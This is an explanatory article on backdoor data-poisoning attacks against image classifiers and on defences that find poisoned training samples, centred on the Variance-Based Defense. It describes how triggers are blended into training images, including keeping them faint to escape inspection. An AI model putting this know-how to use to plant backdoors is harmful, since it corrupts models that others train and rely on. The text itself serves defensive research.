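# Detecting backdoor-poisoned training samples with trained pattern detectors and self-training

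## What is a blended backdoor, and what must a detector find?

A backdoor attack plants a hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model. The model gives normal answers on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it gives an answer the attacker chose in advance. The attacker can plant the backdoor without access to the model by tampering with some of the examples that someone else will train it on. This is called data poisoning.

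Several defences try to find and remove tampered examples before they do harm. In some, the defender works out what the trigger looks like, stamps it onto other images, and trains a small classifier to detect it. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani, 2025) proposes one such method, the Variance-Based Defense (VBD). Its detector also labels suspect images and learns from its own labels, a technique called self-training.

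### A white square on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a collection of colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplanes and cats. Its training set has 5,000 images per class. Suppose an attacker wants to be able to make a classifier label any image an airplane. She paints a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in the bottom right corner of 10% of the training images in each class and labels them all "airplane". These 5,000 images are the poisoned samples, the 45,000 unaltered images are clean samples, and "airplane" is the target class. Aseervatham and colleagues also poisoned 10% of their data, and a 3 by 3 white square was one of their triggers.

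The square covers nine of an image's 1,024 pixel positions, yet a network readily learns to detect it. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which introduced the attack, explains why by describing two networks side by side. One classifies the image, the other detects the trigger, and a final layer changes the classification when the trigger is present. An attacker cannot add a second network, because the user chooses the architecture, but training on poisoned data makes a single network do both jobs. In a poisoned model for handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that appeared to respond only to the trigger. They also poisoned a traffic-sign detector, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger, and it misclassified 90.3% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs.

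### The blending formula

An opaque white square is plain to anyone who looks at the image. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, made the trigger harder to notice by mixing it into the picture like a faint watermark. One formula covers both attacks. Inside the mask, which is the area the trigger occupies, a pixel with value *x* becomes

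(1 − *a*)*x* + *ap*

where *p* is the trigger's value at that position and *a* is the blending factor, the opacity of the trigger on a scale from 0 to 1. Outside the mask nothing changes. At *a* = 1 the original pixel drops out of the formula and the trigger replaces it, which is the BadNets attack. Any smaller *a* gives a blended attack.

The mask can be any size. When Chen and colleagues attacked face recognition, they first spread a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise over the whole photograph, then limited the trigger to a pair of glasses.

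The blending factor sets how far a pixel under the white square moves toward white. Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 255 (white), so *p* = 255. With a blending factor of 10%, a pixel that started at 100 becomes 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 255 = 115.5. The table adds the other two settings and a brighter pixel from the same spot in another image.

| Blending factor | A pixel of 100 becomes | A pixel of 200 becomes | Gap between the two |
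|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 115.5 | 205.5 | 90 |
| 50% | 177.5 | 227.5 | 50 |
| 100% | 255 | 255 | 0 |

At full opacity, every poisoned image has the same pixel values where the trigger is placed, which a defender can look for. At 10% opacity, the pixels there differ between two poisoned images almost as much as they did before, so the trigger is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between photographs. The size of the change, *a*(*p* − *x*), depends on the original pixel value *x* as well as the opacity *a* and the trigger's pixel value *p*. A white square barely changes a pale sky at any opacity, but it changes a dark truck much more.

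Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker can keep the trigger faint in the training data, where somebody might inspect it, and make it stronger when she uses the backdoor. The defender therefore has to find the faint version. They trained one model on images with the random-noise trigger at 20% opacity. The backdoor worked in only 1.83% of cases when the test images carried the trigger at 10%, but in 97.43% of cases at 50%.

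### One target class or all of them

The airplane example is an all-to-one attack, since images from every class end up under one label. In an all-to-all attack, every class is a target. Gu and colleagues ran an all-to-all attack on handwritten digits in which the trigger shifted each digit's classification to the next digit, so a 3 with the trigger was classified as a 4. Aseervatham and colleagues did the same with CIFAR-10's ten classes, relabelling 10% of each class as the next class and placing the trigger in a different position for each class.

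If the attacker overwrites the original images, the all-to-one attack increases the airplane class to 9,500 images, more than half of them poisoned, and reduces every other class to 4,500. That imbalance alone would look odd in a data set that started with equal classes. It is a weak clue when classes start out unequal. Chen and colleagues, for example, found the label counts in their face data so uneven before any poisoning that an inflated class would not stand out. The all-to-all attack leaves each class with exactly 5,000 images, 500 of them poisoned, so the class counts don't reveal it. The poisoned share is also far smaller than in the airplane class under the all-to-one attack, and the defender has to recover ten triggers instead of one.

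### Why test accuracy does not reveal the attack

Developers normally test a model on images it did not see in training. Those images carry no trigger, so the hidden behaviour never shows. *Prompting the Unseen* (2024) reports that ResNet18, a common image classifier, got 93.7% of CIFAR-10 test images right when trained on clean data, 93.6% after a BadNets attack, and 93.4% after a blended attack. On a test set of 10,000 images, the attacked models would make 10 to 30 more mistakes, which a developer might put down to chance. In Chen and colleagues' face-recognition experiments, the clean model scored 97.83% and models poisoned with the glasses trigger scored between 97.50% and 98.00%, so some of them may have looked slightly better than the clean one.

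The US standards agency, NIST (2025), distinguishes poisoning attacks that degrade a model's overall performance, which ordinary performance measurements usually reveal, from backdoor attacks, which affect only a small set of inputs.

The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class, would expose a backdoor. It was 100% and 99.8% for the two poisoned ResNet18 models. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) excludes images that already belong to the target class, while *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the rate over the whole test set. Excluding those images is better, because otherwise a model without a backdoor would score about 10% on CIFAR-10 by correctly classifying images from the target class, airplane. Under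 either definition, only someone who has the trigger can measure the rate, and at the start only the attacker has it.

Looking for strange images does not help much either. Chen and colleagues averaged all the training images and discarded the 5% farthest from that average. This removed no poisoned samples when they tested it on two of their attacks, including the blended glasses.

### What the attacker and the defender have

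Aseervatham and colleagues assume an attacker, for instance an insider, who has full access to the training data and poisons it before passing it on, but does not run the training. Qi and colleagues let the attacker alter up to half of the data set and assume she may know the victim's model, training method and likely defences. Chen and colleagues assume a much weaker attacker, who has seen neither the model nor the rest of the data, and their attacks still worked.

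The defender has the data set and can inspect it, change it, and train as many models on it as time allows. The defender does not know whether the data set is poisoned or, if it is, what the trigger looks like, where it sits, how opaque it is, which class or classes it targets, or how many samples carry it.

Researchers disagree about whether the defender should also have some images known to be clean. Qi and colleagues allow between 250 and 2,000 for CIFAR-10 and argue that a defender can take and label some photographs. SCAn and AGPD, two detectors that examine a network's internal responses, use ten clean images per class by default. VBD uses none. The VBD paper argues that verified data may be unobtainable in practice or may itself be corrupted, and Abbasi and colleagues also list limited access to trusted data as a constraint on real defences. How much this matters depends on the task.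 At ten images per class, CIFAR-10 requires only 100 checked photographs of subjects such as cats and trucks, which are easy to collect. Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, requires 2,000, and in a field such as medical imaging an expert would have to check each one.

VBD has no clean data to work from, so it assumes that the trigger is static, meaning that the same pattern appears in the same place in every poisoned image of a class. BadNets and the blended attack both fit this assumption. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, classes both triggers as static, with the BadNets trigger visible and confined to a small area and the blended trigger invisible and spread over the whole image. Aseervatham and colleagues argue that the restriction is realistic because a static trigger takes little skill, whereas triggers that change with each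 image generally require control over the training process as well. Many such attacks do require that control, but *BackdoorBench* lists at least one, SSBA, that fits a different trigger to each image and needs access only to the data.

### How to score a detector

A detector flags the training samples it classifies as poisoned. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned. Recall, which Qi and colleagues call the true positive rate, is the share of poisoned samples that the detector flags. Suppose a detector flags 5,200 images in the airplane example, and 4,800 of them are poisoned. Its precision is 4,800 / 5,200, or 92.3%, and its recall is 4,800 / 5,000, or 96%.

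The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 94.1% here. It stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a detector can't score well by raising one at the expense of the other. A detector that flagged all 50,000 images would have perfect recall but 10% precision, and its F1 score would be 18%. Accuracy would be a poor substitute, because a detector that flagged nothing would still classify 90% of the images correctly.

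F1 gives equal weight to missed poisoned samples and wrongly flagged clean ones, but missed poisoned samples are worse for the defender. Losing 400 clean images out of 45,000 will hardly hurt the final model. The 200 poisoned samples the detector missed stay in the training data, and they may be enough to keep the backdoor working.

### From poisoned data to a clean model

VBD begins by recovering the trigger. It trains a network on the poisoned data that is small enough to learn the trigger well but the real task badly, and uses it to identify the suspect classes and the pixels that reveal the attack. The defender then stamps the recovered trigger onto images from the other classes. The stamped images serve as synthetic poisoned samples, or positives, and the unstamped originals serve as clean examples.

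The defender uses both sets to train one pattern detector for each recovered trigger. Instead of the raw image, the detector reads input gradients, which measure how strongly each pixel affects the small network's decision. After a few rounds it starts labeling the images in the suspect class and continues training on those labels and the synthetic examples. Finally, it checks the whole training set. The defender then removes the flagged samples and trains a fresh model on the rest, or uses the flagged samples to repair a model that already has the backdoor. The whole method depends on the first step, because a detector that has learned the wrong pattern will flag the wrong images.

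## How is the trigger recovered before a detector is trained?

VBD recovers the trigger in four stages. It picks suspect images from every class, flags the classes that look poisoned, extracts a pattern from each flagged class, and tests whether the pattern works.

### A network that learns the trigger and little else

Aseervatham and colleagues call VBD's small network the simple poisoned model. The smallest version has a single convolution layer, which slides small filters over the image and records where each one matches. That is enough to detect a white square in a corner, but telling a cat from a dog takes combinations of edges, textures and shapes, which ordinary networks build over many layers. After training on the poisoned CIFAR-10 data, the small network should therefore classify the stamped images as airplanes almost every time and make many mistakes on the other images.

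If so, the poisoned images get the highest scores. For each class, VBD takes the images that the network assigns to their given label, ranks them by predicted probability, and keeps the top 20 as suspects. It does this for all ten classes because the defender does not yet know which one the attacker targeted. In a clean class, the top 20 are just the images that are easiest to classify.

The networks train on 80% of the data, and the search for the trigger uses the other 20%. In the airplane example, that 20% contains about 1,900 images labeled "airplane". About 1,000 of them are poisoned, so VBD has many poisoned images to choose from.

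Independent evidence supports ranking images this way. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) trained a full-size ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with a blended trigger in 10% of the images. They sorted the images by reverse cross-entropy, a loss that, for an image with a fixed label, equals a constant times (1 − *P*), where *P* is the predicted probability of that label. Sorting by low loss is therefore the same as sorting by high confidence. Most of the images with the lowest losses were poisoned, but some clean images had losses just as low, and no fixed cut-off separated the two groups.

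Their defence, HARVEY, deals with the overlap by sorting the data repeatedly. In each round, it trains a new model on the half of the data with the lowest loss, makes that model unlearn the other half, and sorts again. The split settled after about ten rounds, but most of the clean images in the target class were still on the poisoned side. Zhao and Wressnegger had to return to the model from the first round to separate them.

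VBD makes a single pass, so keeping only the 20 top-ranked images is sensible. The HARVEY result also suggests that the most likely contaminants are real airplanes. They share a label with the poisoned images, and a network that has learned to predict "airplane" too readily will assign high confidence to both.

### From a suspect class to one pixel

Every class now has 20 suspects, though perhaps only one class is poisoned. To find it, VBD takes the network's raw output for each class and subtracts the highest raw output for any other class. It then computes the input gradient of this margin, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would alter it. In a poisoned image, the pixels under the trigger should affect the margin far more than the rest. VBD averages the gradients of the class's 20 suspects and picks the pixel where the average is largest in absolute value.

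VBD then tests whether this pixel matters more to the suspects than to the lowest-scoring images in the same class, which it treats as clean. For each image, it records the pixel's importance, which is the largest absolute gradient among its three colour channels. It then compares the two groups with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both groups came from the same distribution, and VBD treats the class as potentially poisoned when the p-value is below 0.01. With 20 images in each group, the gap would have to reach 55 percentage points, as it would if 15 suspects but only 4 comparison images exceeded some level of importance.

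This test can flag a clean class more easily than the 1% threshold suggests. VBD chooses the pixel because its gradient is large in the suspects, then tests it on those same suspects, which biases the comparison toward finding a difference. Gradients may also differ between images the network classifies confidently and those it doesn't, with no trigger involved. Even an unbiased test at this threshold would wrongly flag about two of Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes on average if all were clean. The test can narrow down the classes, but the defender needs a further check before calling any of them poisoned.

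### Copying the pattern out of the images

For each class that remains, VBD turns the averaged gradient into a mask.

1. It collapses the three colour channels into one number per pixel, the square root of the sum of their squares, and rescales the results so that they run from 0 to 1.
2. It applies a Gaussian blur, which replaces each value with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. Pixels next to an important pixel now count as well.
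3. It splits the pixels into two groups with Otsu's method, which finds the threshold that makes the values within each group as similar as possible. The pixels above the threshold form the gradient mask.
4. It measures how much each pixel varies across the 20 suspects, rescales that to run from 0 to 1, and subtracts it from 1, so that a steady pixel gets a high value. It multiplies these values by the gradient mask and applies Otsu's method again.

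The pixels left after the last step are the candidate mask. VBD then averages the 20 suspect images, and the part of the average under the mask is the candidate pattern.

A trigger pixel should be both influential and steady. Either criterion alone would also select pixels outside the trigger. The network may rely on a pixel because it helps recognise real airplanes, and a corner may be steady because most of the suspects have sky there.

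An opaque white square is easy to recover. Its nine pixels have the value 255 in every poisoned suspect, so their variance is zero and their mean is exactly the attacker's colour. With a blended trigger, the mean is a mixture of the trigger's colour and the original pixels. If the original pixels average 120, the mean under a white square is 187.5 at 50% opacity and 133.5 at 10%, which is barely lighter than the background. Aseervatham and colleagues show an example from Tiny ImageNet with a 3 by 3 white square at 50% opacity. VBD found the right place and roughly the right shape but could not fully recover the colour.

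### Does the pattern change other images' labels?

In stage 4, VBD stamps the candidate pattern onto images from the other classes and runs the simple poisoned model on them. If the pattern came from the airplane class, the defender counts how many stamped cat and truck images the model labels "airplane". This gives an attack success rate, measured with the recovered trigger instead of the attacker's. The defender sets a minimum rate and discards every pattern below it.

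The check should remove most of the clean classes that the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test failed to exclude, since an arbitrary patch of an average airplane is unlikely to turn trucks into airplanes. It may also reject a real trigger. If the trigger was added at 10% opacity, the network has learned to react to a slight brightening of whatever lies under the square, but the recovered pattern is a mid-grey patch. At full strength, this patch covers the original pixels and may brighten them very little or even darken them, so the network may not react even when the patch is in the right place.

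### Three networks instead of one

All of this depends on a network that is large enough to learn the trigger but too small to do well on the real task. The right size varies with the data and the trigger, so the defender can't know it in advance. Aseervatham and colleagues therefore run the four stages separately with each of three networks. One has a single convolution layer with 64 filters, another has two layers with 10 filters each, and the third has two layers with 16 filters each.

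Aseervatham and colleagues count a class as poisoned if even one network yields a pattern that passes stage 4. This makes VBD less likely to miss a poisoned class than a majority vote would, an option they also mention, but it causes more false alarms.

Later stages need one network and one pattern per class. Where several are available, VBD picks the pair with the highest score:

score = 0.6 × (1 − accuracy) + 0.4 × attack success rate

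Accuracy here is the network's accuracy on its training data, and lower is better. Suppose one network has 50% accuracy and a pattern that succeeds 95% of the time, while another has 65% accuracy and a pattern that always succeeds. The first scores 0.30 + 0.38 = 0.68 and the second 0.21 + 0.40 = 0.61, so VBD keeps the first. With these weights, a 10-point drop in accuracy offsets a 15-point drop in attack success.

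The formula would be risky without the filter before it. A network that had learned nothing, with 10% accuracy and a pattern that never worked, would score 0.54, close to the 0.58 of a network with 70% accuracy and a perfect pattern. The minimum success rate in stage 4 removes the useless network before the scores are compared, so setting that minimum very low to catch faint triggers also makes the choice between networks less reliable.

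### Why faint triggers are hard to recover

The fourth step of the mask calculation is to look for pixels that vary little across the suspects. How much these pixels vary depends on the opacity. The following calculation, which is not from the VBD paper, combines the blending formula with the standard error of a variance estimate.

Under the trigger, a pixel with value *x* becomes (1 − *a*)*x* + *ap*. From one poisoned image to the next, *x* changes while the blending factor *a* and the trigger value *p* stay the same. Adding the constant *ap* does not affect the variance, and multiplying by (1 − *a*) multiplies the variance by the square of that number:

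variance under the trigger = (1 − *a*)² × original variance

VBD has to estimate this variance from 20 images. If pixel values follow a normal distribution, a variance estimated from *n* images has a relative standard error of √(2 / (*n* − 1)). For 20 images this is about 0.32, so an estimate is typically off by about a third.

| Blending factor | Share of the variance that remains | Drop, in standard errors | Ordinary pixels that look as steady by chance |
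|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.6 | about 300 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 1.1 | about 120 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 2.3 | fewer than 1 |
| 100% | 0 | 3.1 | 0 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 1,015 pixels outside a 3 by 3 trigger. The last column shows how many of them would have an estimated variance as low as the trigger's by chance if all pixels had the same true variance. The trigger stands out at 50% opacity, but at 10% its nine pixels cannot be distinguished from about 300 others.

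The normal distribution is only an approximation, because brightness can't go below 0 or above 255. If values were spread evenly over that range, the standard error would be about 0.21, which is still larger than the 19% drop at 10% opacity. Real photographs also vary more in some places than in others, which makes a small drop even harder to detect.

The method can still work when the trigger is faint, because the mask uses the gradient as well as the variance. The main drawback is that the variance no longer removes the neighbouring pixels that the blur included, but the gradient can still locate the square. This is probably why VBD still found most of the poisoned images on CIFAR-10 at 10% opacity when only one class was the target.

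Using more suspects would reduce the error. VBD would need a little over 220 poisoned images for the 19% drop to equal two standard errors. The held-out fifth has about 1,000 poisoned images in the airplane class, so the defender could use more suspects. In an all-to-all attack on CIFAR-10, it has only about 100 poisoned images per class, so reaching 220 suspects would mean including clean images.

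Tiny ImageNet is worse still. Each of its classes has 500 training images, so an all-to-all attack that poisons 10% leaves about 10 poisoned images per class in the held-out fifth. At least half of the 20 suspects must then be clean, and this can turn the variance test upside down. Suppose the original pixels have a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 60, which gives a variance of 3,600. If ten suspects have an opaque white pixel at some position and the other ten have ordinary values there, the variance at that position is

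½ × 60² + ¼ × (255 − 120)² ≈ 6,356

The trigger pixel now varies more than the pixels around it, because its brightness differs greatly between two groups of suspects. Aseervatham and colleagues had their weakest results with all-to-all attacks on Tiny ImageNet, and they note that triggers below 50% opacity are hard to extract with VBD in all-to-all attacks generally. They do not name a cause, but a shortage of poisoned suspects would explain part of the difficulty.

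### Searching for the trigger by optimisation

The best-known way to recover a trigger, *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), works from the finished model rather than the training data. It assumes that the defender also has a set of correctly labelled clean images. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that would make the model assign every image to that class. For an ordinary class, the change has to cover a large part of the picture, but because the attacker has built a shortcut to the target class, the change needed there is no larger than the trigger.

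The search adjusts a mask *m* and a pattern to make this sum as small as possible:

classification loss of the stamped images + λ × size of *m*

The loss is high when stamped images keep their old labels. The values of *m* range from 0 to 1, so each pixel has its own blending factor, and the size of *m* is the sum of these values. The weight λ balances the two terms, and Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the pattern changes the label of more than 99% of the images. Once every class has a pattern, they compare the mask sizes and flag any class whose mask is smaller than the median by more than twice the typical deviation from the median.

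This flagged the target class in all six backdoored models tested and no class in the matching clean models. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 people, it also flagged 23 classes that were not targets. In the four models with a BadNets backdoor, the recovered square was in the right place but too small. A 16-pixel trigger had a recovered mask size of 12.0 in a digit classifier and 14.7 in a traffic-sign classifier, and a 576-pixel trigger had one of 171 in a second face model. Wang and colleagues explain that the model may not have learned the trigger's exact shape and colour, and that the size penalty removes any pixel the backdoor doesn't need. In the other two models, which an attacker had modified by a different method, the recovered patterns were in different places from the real triggers and were about a sixth and an eleventh of their size.

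Optimisation recovers the pattern the model responds to most easily, which can differ from the trigger the attacker put into the images. This difference hardly matters for repairing a model, which only requires a pattern that sets off the backdoor, but it matters a good deal for finding poisoned training images, because the detector has to recognise the trigger they actually contain.

Neural Cleanse also needs most classes to be clean, since a small mask only stands out among larger ones. An all-to-all attack breaks this condition because every class has a shortcut. In a traffic-sign model with 43 classes, the comparison became unreliable once more than eight classes had their own backdoor, although the recovered triggers still looked right. Large triggers cause a similar problem, and on 32 by 32 pixel traffic signs the method stopped working when the square trigger was larger than 14 by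 14 pixels. Running time grows with the number of classes. For the 1,283-person model, the search took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total, and a faster version of the search reduced this to 1.3 hours.

Optimised patterns have to be compared by size, because a high success rate alone does not show that a pattern is a real trigger. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reports tests of Neural Cleanse on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, in which the search found patterns with a success rate of about 99% for both clean and backdoored classes. Only the mask sizes differed. A search that can alter every pixel until the label changes will nearly always find a pattern that works. VBD keeps every pattern that works in stage 4, but it copies each one from the data and never tunes it to succeed, so a high success rate there is much better evidence of a real trigger.

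The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) describes later backdoors that Miah and colleagues designed specifically to evade trigger recovery. It also describes DeBackdoor, a later recovery method that tries shapes, patches and blended patterns using only the model's outputs and a clean sample smaller than 1% of the training set.

### Adding the pattern and taking it away

In *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) propose a defence closer to VBD in its aims. Their defender has the training set and controls training, but has no images known to be clean. They assume the attacker adds the same small pattern *v* to each poisoned image, so *x* becomes *x* + *v*.

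The defender trains an ordinary classifier on the suspect data and then, for every ordered pair of source and target classes, searches for a pattern with two properties. Adding the pattern to source images should make the classifier assign at least 95% of them to the target class, and subtracting it from images labeled as the target should move as many as possible out of that class. The second property makes up for the lack of clean data. If the pattern is the real trigger, subtracting it from a poisoned image restores something close to the original, such as a cat or truck, and the classifier labels it accordingly. Such a small change hardly affects the classification of a clean image from the target class, such as an airplane. The search keeps the pattern small by starting from a blank one and stopping as soon as it reaches 95%. A statistical test then checks whether images from other classes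 can be moved into any one class with an unusually small pattern. If so, the defender removes every image labeled as that class whose predicted label changes when the pattern is subtracted.

Xiang and colleagues tried 18 attacks on CIFAR-10 with two networks each. They detected every attack and named the right target class, with one false alarm in 12 runs on clean data. They removed between 83% and 100% of the poisoned images, along with up to 20.9% of the clean images in the target class. After retraining, no attack succeeded more than 4.9% of the time.

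One of the triggers that Xiang and colleagues recovered was a chessboard pattern that shifted every other pixel by only 2 brightness levels out of 255. By comparison, a white square at 10% opacity shifts a pixel with brightness 100 by 15.5 levels. The square covers far fewer pixels, so the two triggers are not equally hard to find, but the result shows a trigger can be almost invisible and still recoverable. Xiang and colleagues look for the trigger's effect on the classifier and do not depend on how much a pixel varies.

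The two defences make incompatible assumptions about how the attacker applies the trigger. Blending a white square into an image changes dark pixels more than pale ones, so subtracting one fixed pattern reverses it only approximately. At full opacity the square replaces the original pixels, and subtraction cannot recover them. Adding a constant to a pixel, however, leaves its variance across images unchanged unless the result runs past black or white. VBD's variance criterion would therefore detect almost no trace of the triggers in Xiang and colleagues' experiments, even though they are static triggers, the kind VBD is meant for.

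The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of classes: CIFAR-10 has 90 ordered pairs of classes, and Tiny ImageNet has 39,800. The statistical test treats one class at a time as the possible target and uses all the others to estimate what is normal. An all-to-all attack would distort that estimate.

### Why VBD does not solve its own optimisation problem

Aseervatham and colleagues do write down an optimisation problem. It looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

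loss of stamped clean images + λ × size of mask + γ × variance under the mask

The first two terms come from Neural Cleanse. The third, weighted by γ, favours positions that change little across the poisoned images of the class, so the recovered trigger depends on the data the attacker tampered with.

They then leave the problem unsolved, for three reasons. The first term requires the clean images and the third requires the poisoned ones, which the defender is still trying to separate. The search may take a long time. It may also end in adversarial noise, a pattern that exploits a weakness in the network that no attacker planted. They consider this a particular danger when the network is not robust, and a deliberately undersized network trained for 20 passes over the data is unlikely to be robust.

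The four stages handle each term separately. The 20 suspects replace the poisoned set, and images from other classes replace the clean one. Thresholding the gradient keeps the mask small, the second threshold favours steady pixels, and the success rate in stage 4 tests what the first term would have optimised. This avoids a long search and gives the defender a pattern in colours close to those in the poisoned images, which is useful for making training examples. However, a bad choice of suspects is hard to undo. An optimiser could keep adjusting a poor mask until it worked, whereas VBD can only reject the pattern. If all three networks fail for a class, VBD trains no detector for it, and its poisoned images stay in the data.

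## Why does the detector read gradients instead of pixels?

Once VBD has recovered a pattern, the defender could stamp it onto clean images and train a detector to find it in the pixels. Aseervatham and colleagues also run each image through the simple poisoned model and give the detector the input gradient instead of the image.

### What the detector receives

The detector gets the same margin gradient that VBD used to recover the trigger, but computed for each image separately instead of averaged over 20 suspects. If airplane is the suspect class, the margin is the network's raw output, or logit, for airplane minus the highest other logit. For a CIFAR-10 image, the gradient has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers in the same layout as the image.

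The airplane detector always gets the gradient of the airplane margin, whatever the image's label. Its first training examples are non-airplane images, such as trucks and cats, with and without the stamp. If VBD used the truck margin for a plain truck and the airplane margin for a stamped one, the detector could tell them apart by which margin was used, without learning the trigger.

### How a trigger changes the gradient

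A network with one hidden layer shows the mechanism. Each hidden unit multiplies the pixels by its input weights and adds a constant. If the result is positive, the unit is active and passes the result on. Otherwise it outputs 0. This rule is the ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. The margin is a weighted sum of the units' outputs, so

gradient = sum over active units of (output weight × input weights)

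where a unit's output weight is its weight toward airplane minus its weight toward the highest-scoring other class. Inactive units contribute nothing, because a tiny change to a pixel leaves their output at 0.

The pixel values affect this sum only by determining which units are active and which other class scores highest. If every unit were always active, two images with the same runner-up class would have identical gradients, and the detector could not tell them apart.

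Take an image of three pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and a network that separates airplanes from trucks. The third pixel is the corner where the attacker puts a white dot. The network has three hidden units:

- The airplane unit computes pixel 1 − pixel 2 and has an output weight of 1.
- The truck unit computes pixel 2 − pixel 1 and has an output weight of −1.
- The trigger unit computes pixel 3 − 0.8 and has an output weight of 10.

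| Image | Pixels | Active units | Margin | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.3, 0.7, 0.4 | truck | −0.4 | 1, −1, 0 |
| Truck, white dot at full opacity | 0.3, 0.7, 1.0 | truck, trigger | 1.6 | 1, −1, 10 |
| Truck, white dot at 50% opacity | 0.3, 0.7, 0.7 | truck | −0.4 | 1, −1, 0 |
| Airplane | 0.8, 0.3, 0.5 | airplane | 0.5 | 1, −1, 0 |
| Airplane, cloud in the corner | 0.8, 0.3, 0.9 | airplane, trigger | 1.5 | 1, −1, 10 |

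The plain truck and plain airplane images have different pixels but the same gradient, so the gradient does not depend on which of the two scenes is shown. The opaque dot changes one pixel by 0.6 and the gradient at that pixel by 10. Any corner brighter than 0.8 produces the same gradient.

In VBD's case, the best reason to prefer gradients may be that they are less sensitive to errors in colour. The recovered pattern often has the wrong colour, especially when the attacker used a blended trigger. For example, a detector trained on the pixels of a recovered grey square would learn to look for grey and might miss the real, whiter square. With gradients, the two squares look the same as long as both activate the same units.

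The table also shows two ways the detector can fail. A dot at 50% opacity clearly changes the pixel but does not reach the unit's threshold, so the gradient is the same as a clean truck's. A network trained on 50% dots would have to learn a lower threshold, which more clean images would cross. The airplane with a cloud in the corner is clean but has the same gradient as the poisoned truck.

Aseervatham and colleagues write that the detector performs better on gradients than on images, but they publish no results for a detector trained on images. It is therefore unclear how large the benefit is, or whether it holds for opaque triggers, which should be easy to find in the pixels. A fair test would train the same detector twice on the same stamped images, once using their gradients and once using their pixels.

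### Why the gradient is steep at the trigger

Chan and Ong (2019), in *Poison as a Cure*, used input gradients to find poisoned images six years before VBD. They start from the chain rule, which for a pixel *x*ᵢ and a loss *E* gives

∂*E*/∂*x*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *g*′(*a*ⱼ) Σₗ *δ*ₗ *w*ⱼₗ

Here *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight from pixel *i* to unit *j* in the first hidden layer, *a*ⱼ is the input to that unit's activation function, and *g*′ is the function's slope, which for a ReLU is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not. The last sum measures how much the loss changes with the unit's output, through its weights *w*ⱼₗ to the next layer. The formula is the same sum over active units as before, extended to deeper networks.

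The formula holds for any such network, poisoned or not. Chan and Ong need two more premises to conclude that the gradient reveals a trigger. The first is that some units respond only to the trigger, which earlier studies had observed. The second is that these units have larger weights than the rest, which Chan and Ong support with a small network they built by hand.

The network's input has *d* ordinary features that each weakly predict the class, averaging +*η* in one class and −*η* in the other, with noise of standard deviation 1. When *η* = 3/√*d*, two hidden units that average these features give more than 99.8% accuracy. The attacker then takes examples from the second class, sets an extra feature to a value *ψ*, and relabels them as the first class. To fit these examples, the network needs a third unit that is active only when the extra feature exceeds a threshold *c* and that outweighs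 the ordinary features combined.

For this to work, the output must rise by more than *η*/(*ψ* − *c*) for each unit of the trigger feature. An ordinary feature has a slope of 1/*d*, so the trigger's slope must be more than *ηd*/(*ψ* − *c*) times as steep. With 3,072 ordinary features, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has colour values, and a trigger one unit above the threshold, that factor is 166. Chan and Ong attribute the effect to a large output weight. The slope itself is not arbitrary, but its division between the unit's input and output is, and the size of the output weight depends on that division.

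By the same calculation, a faint trigger should need a steeper slope, if the network learns the trigger at all, because it barely exceeds the threshold and *ψ* − *c* is small. A trigger spread over many pixels should need less slope at each of them.

### Finding the signal in noisy gradients

Real gradients are much messier. Chan and Ong show the gradients of individual poisoned and clean images from the "dog" class. The poisoned images are cats with another picture overlaid at 20% opacity. Chan and Ong consider these gradients too noisy for anyone to make out the trigger, so they look at all the gradients of a class together.

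They model the gradient *z* of an image labelled with the target class as

*z* = *θμ* + *g*

where *μ* is a signal common to all poisoned images and *g* is random noise with variance *σ*² in every direction. The variable *θ* is 1 for poisoned images, which make up a share *ε* of the class, and 0 for clean ones. The average of *zz*ᵀ over the class is then

*εμμ*ᵀ + *σ*²*I*

where *I* is the identity matrix. Multiplying this matrix by *μ* gives (*ε*‖*μ*‖² + *σ*²)*μ*, so *μ* is an eigenvector. Every direction at right angles to *μ* has the smaller eigenvalue *σ*². The leading eigenvector therefore points along the trigger signal whenever the class contains any poisoned images. Noise adds equally to all directions, while the poisoned images add to only one.

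In practice the method has four steps.

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the poisoned data, compute the gradient of each image in the class, and scale it to length 1.
2. Find the leading direction with a singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation.
3. Project each gradient onto this direction, which gives one number per image. Clean images should fall near 0 and poisoned ones away from it.
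4. Fit a mixture of two normal distributions to these numbers and treat the smaller group as poisoned.

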